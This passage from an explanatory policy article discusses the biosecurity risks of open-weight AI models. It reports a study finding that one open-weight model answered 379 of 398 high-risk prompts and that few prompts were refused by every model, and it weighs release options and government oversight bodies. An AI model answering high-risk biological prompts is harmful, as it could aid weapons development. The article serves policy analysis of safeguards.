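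Open models also weaken the protections on closed ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open ones at about four months, and warns that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. Marshall and colleagues found that one open-weight model alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, and that only ten prompts were reliably refused by every model in the study. BioTIER doesn't measure whether answers are correct or useful, and an older model's may be neither, but newer open models will be more accurate. If they are just as permissive, a closed developer's strict filters delay access to a given level of knowledge by only a few months.

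The strongest reason for caution about releasing open weights is that a developer can't take them back. Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals by 28 points after launch, and Anthropic could switch its filters back on when it found they were off by mistake. Reflection can publish a safer version of Beam, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. A developer of open weights therefore has to be right about the risk on the day of release, including the risk from tools and training methods that don't exist yet. That requires more evidence than Beam's 20-person trial provided. Reflection says it has begun wet-lab trials for its more capable models.

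A developer has options between publishing a model's full weights and withholding them. It could publish the weights of a model trained without data on the most dangerous topics and keep a fuller version on its own servers for vetted scientists. It could also offer a hosted version first, wait a few months, and publish the weights only if outside testers and its own monitoring had found no serious problem. Neither option removes the risk, but both would give the developer some evidence before it makes a decision it can't undo.

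### What governments can and cannot do

Three government-backed bodies work in this area, and none appears to have the power to block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does research and tests models. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among its main concerns and described the institute's job as building scientific evidence to help policymakers. AISI can warn a company or a minister about a model, but it depends on others to act.

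CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a similar role in testing and standards. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University wants CAISI to identify the worst biological outcomes first, then the AI capabilities that could lead to them, and only then design its tests. The centre worries that CAISI might otherwise focus on lesser risks or produce tests that aren't rigorous enough. Better tests would give the US government firmer grounds to object but wouldn't give CAISI a veto.

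The UK announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed up to £100 million, in forms such as computing, model credits and technical support. Both will give the lab trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind will look to do the same.

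The lab will be a good trial of trusted access because it is mainly a user of advanced models, and its scientists will need to ask questions that public versions refuse. But up to two thirds of its initial resources come from two companies whose models create some of the risk, so it would be badly placed to judge whether they should release a model. That task stays with AISI, which received more new money in the same announcement than the government gave the lab, according to Reid in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*.

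The European Union has gone further than the UK or the US in imposing binding duties. Its AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Marshall and colleagues think any law requiring biosecurity tests before release should refer to shared benchmarks, so that companies can't pick the easiest ones. A legal duty to test would matter most for open-weight models, because a government can only usefully object before the weights are published. If it learns of a problem with a hosted model after launch, it can still press the company to restrict access.
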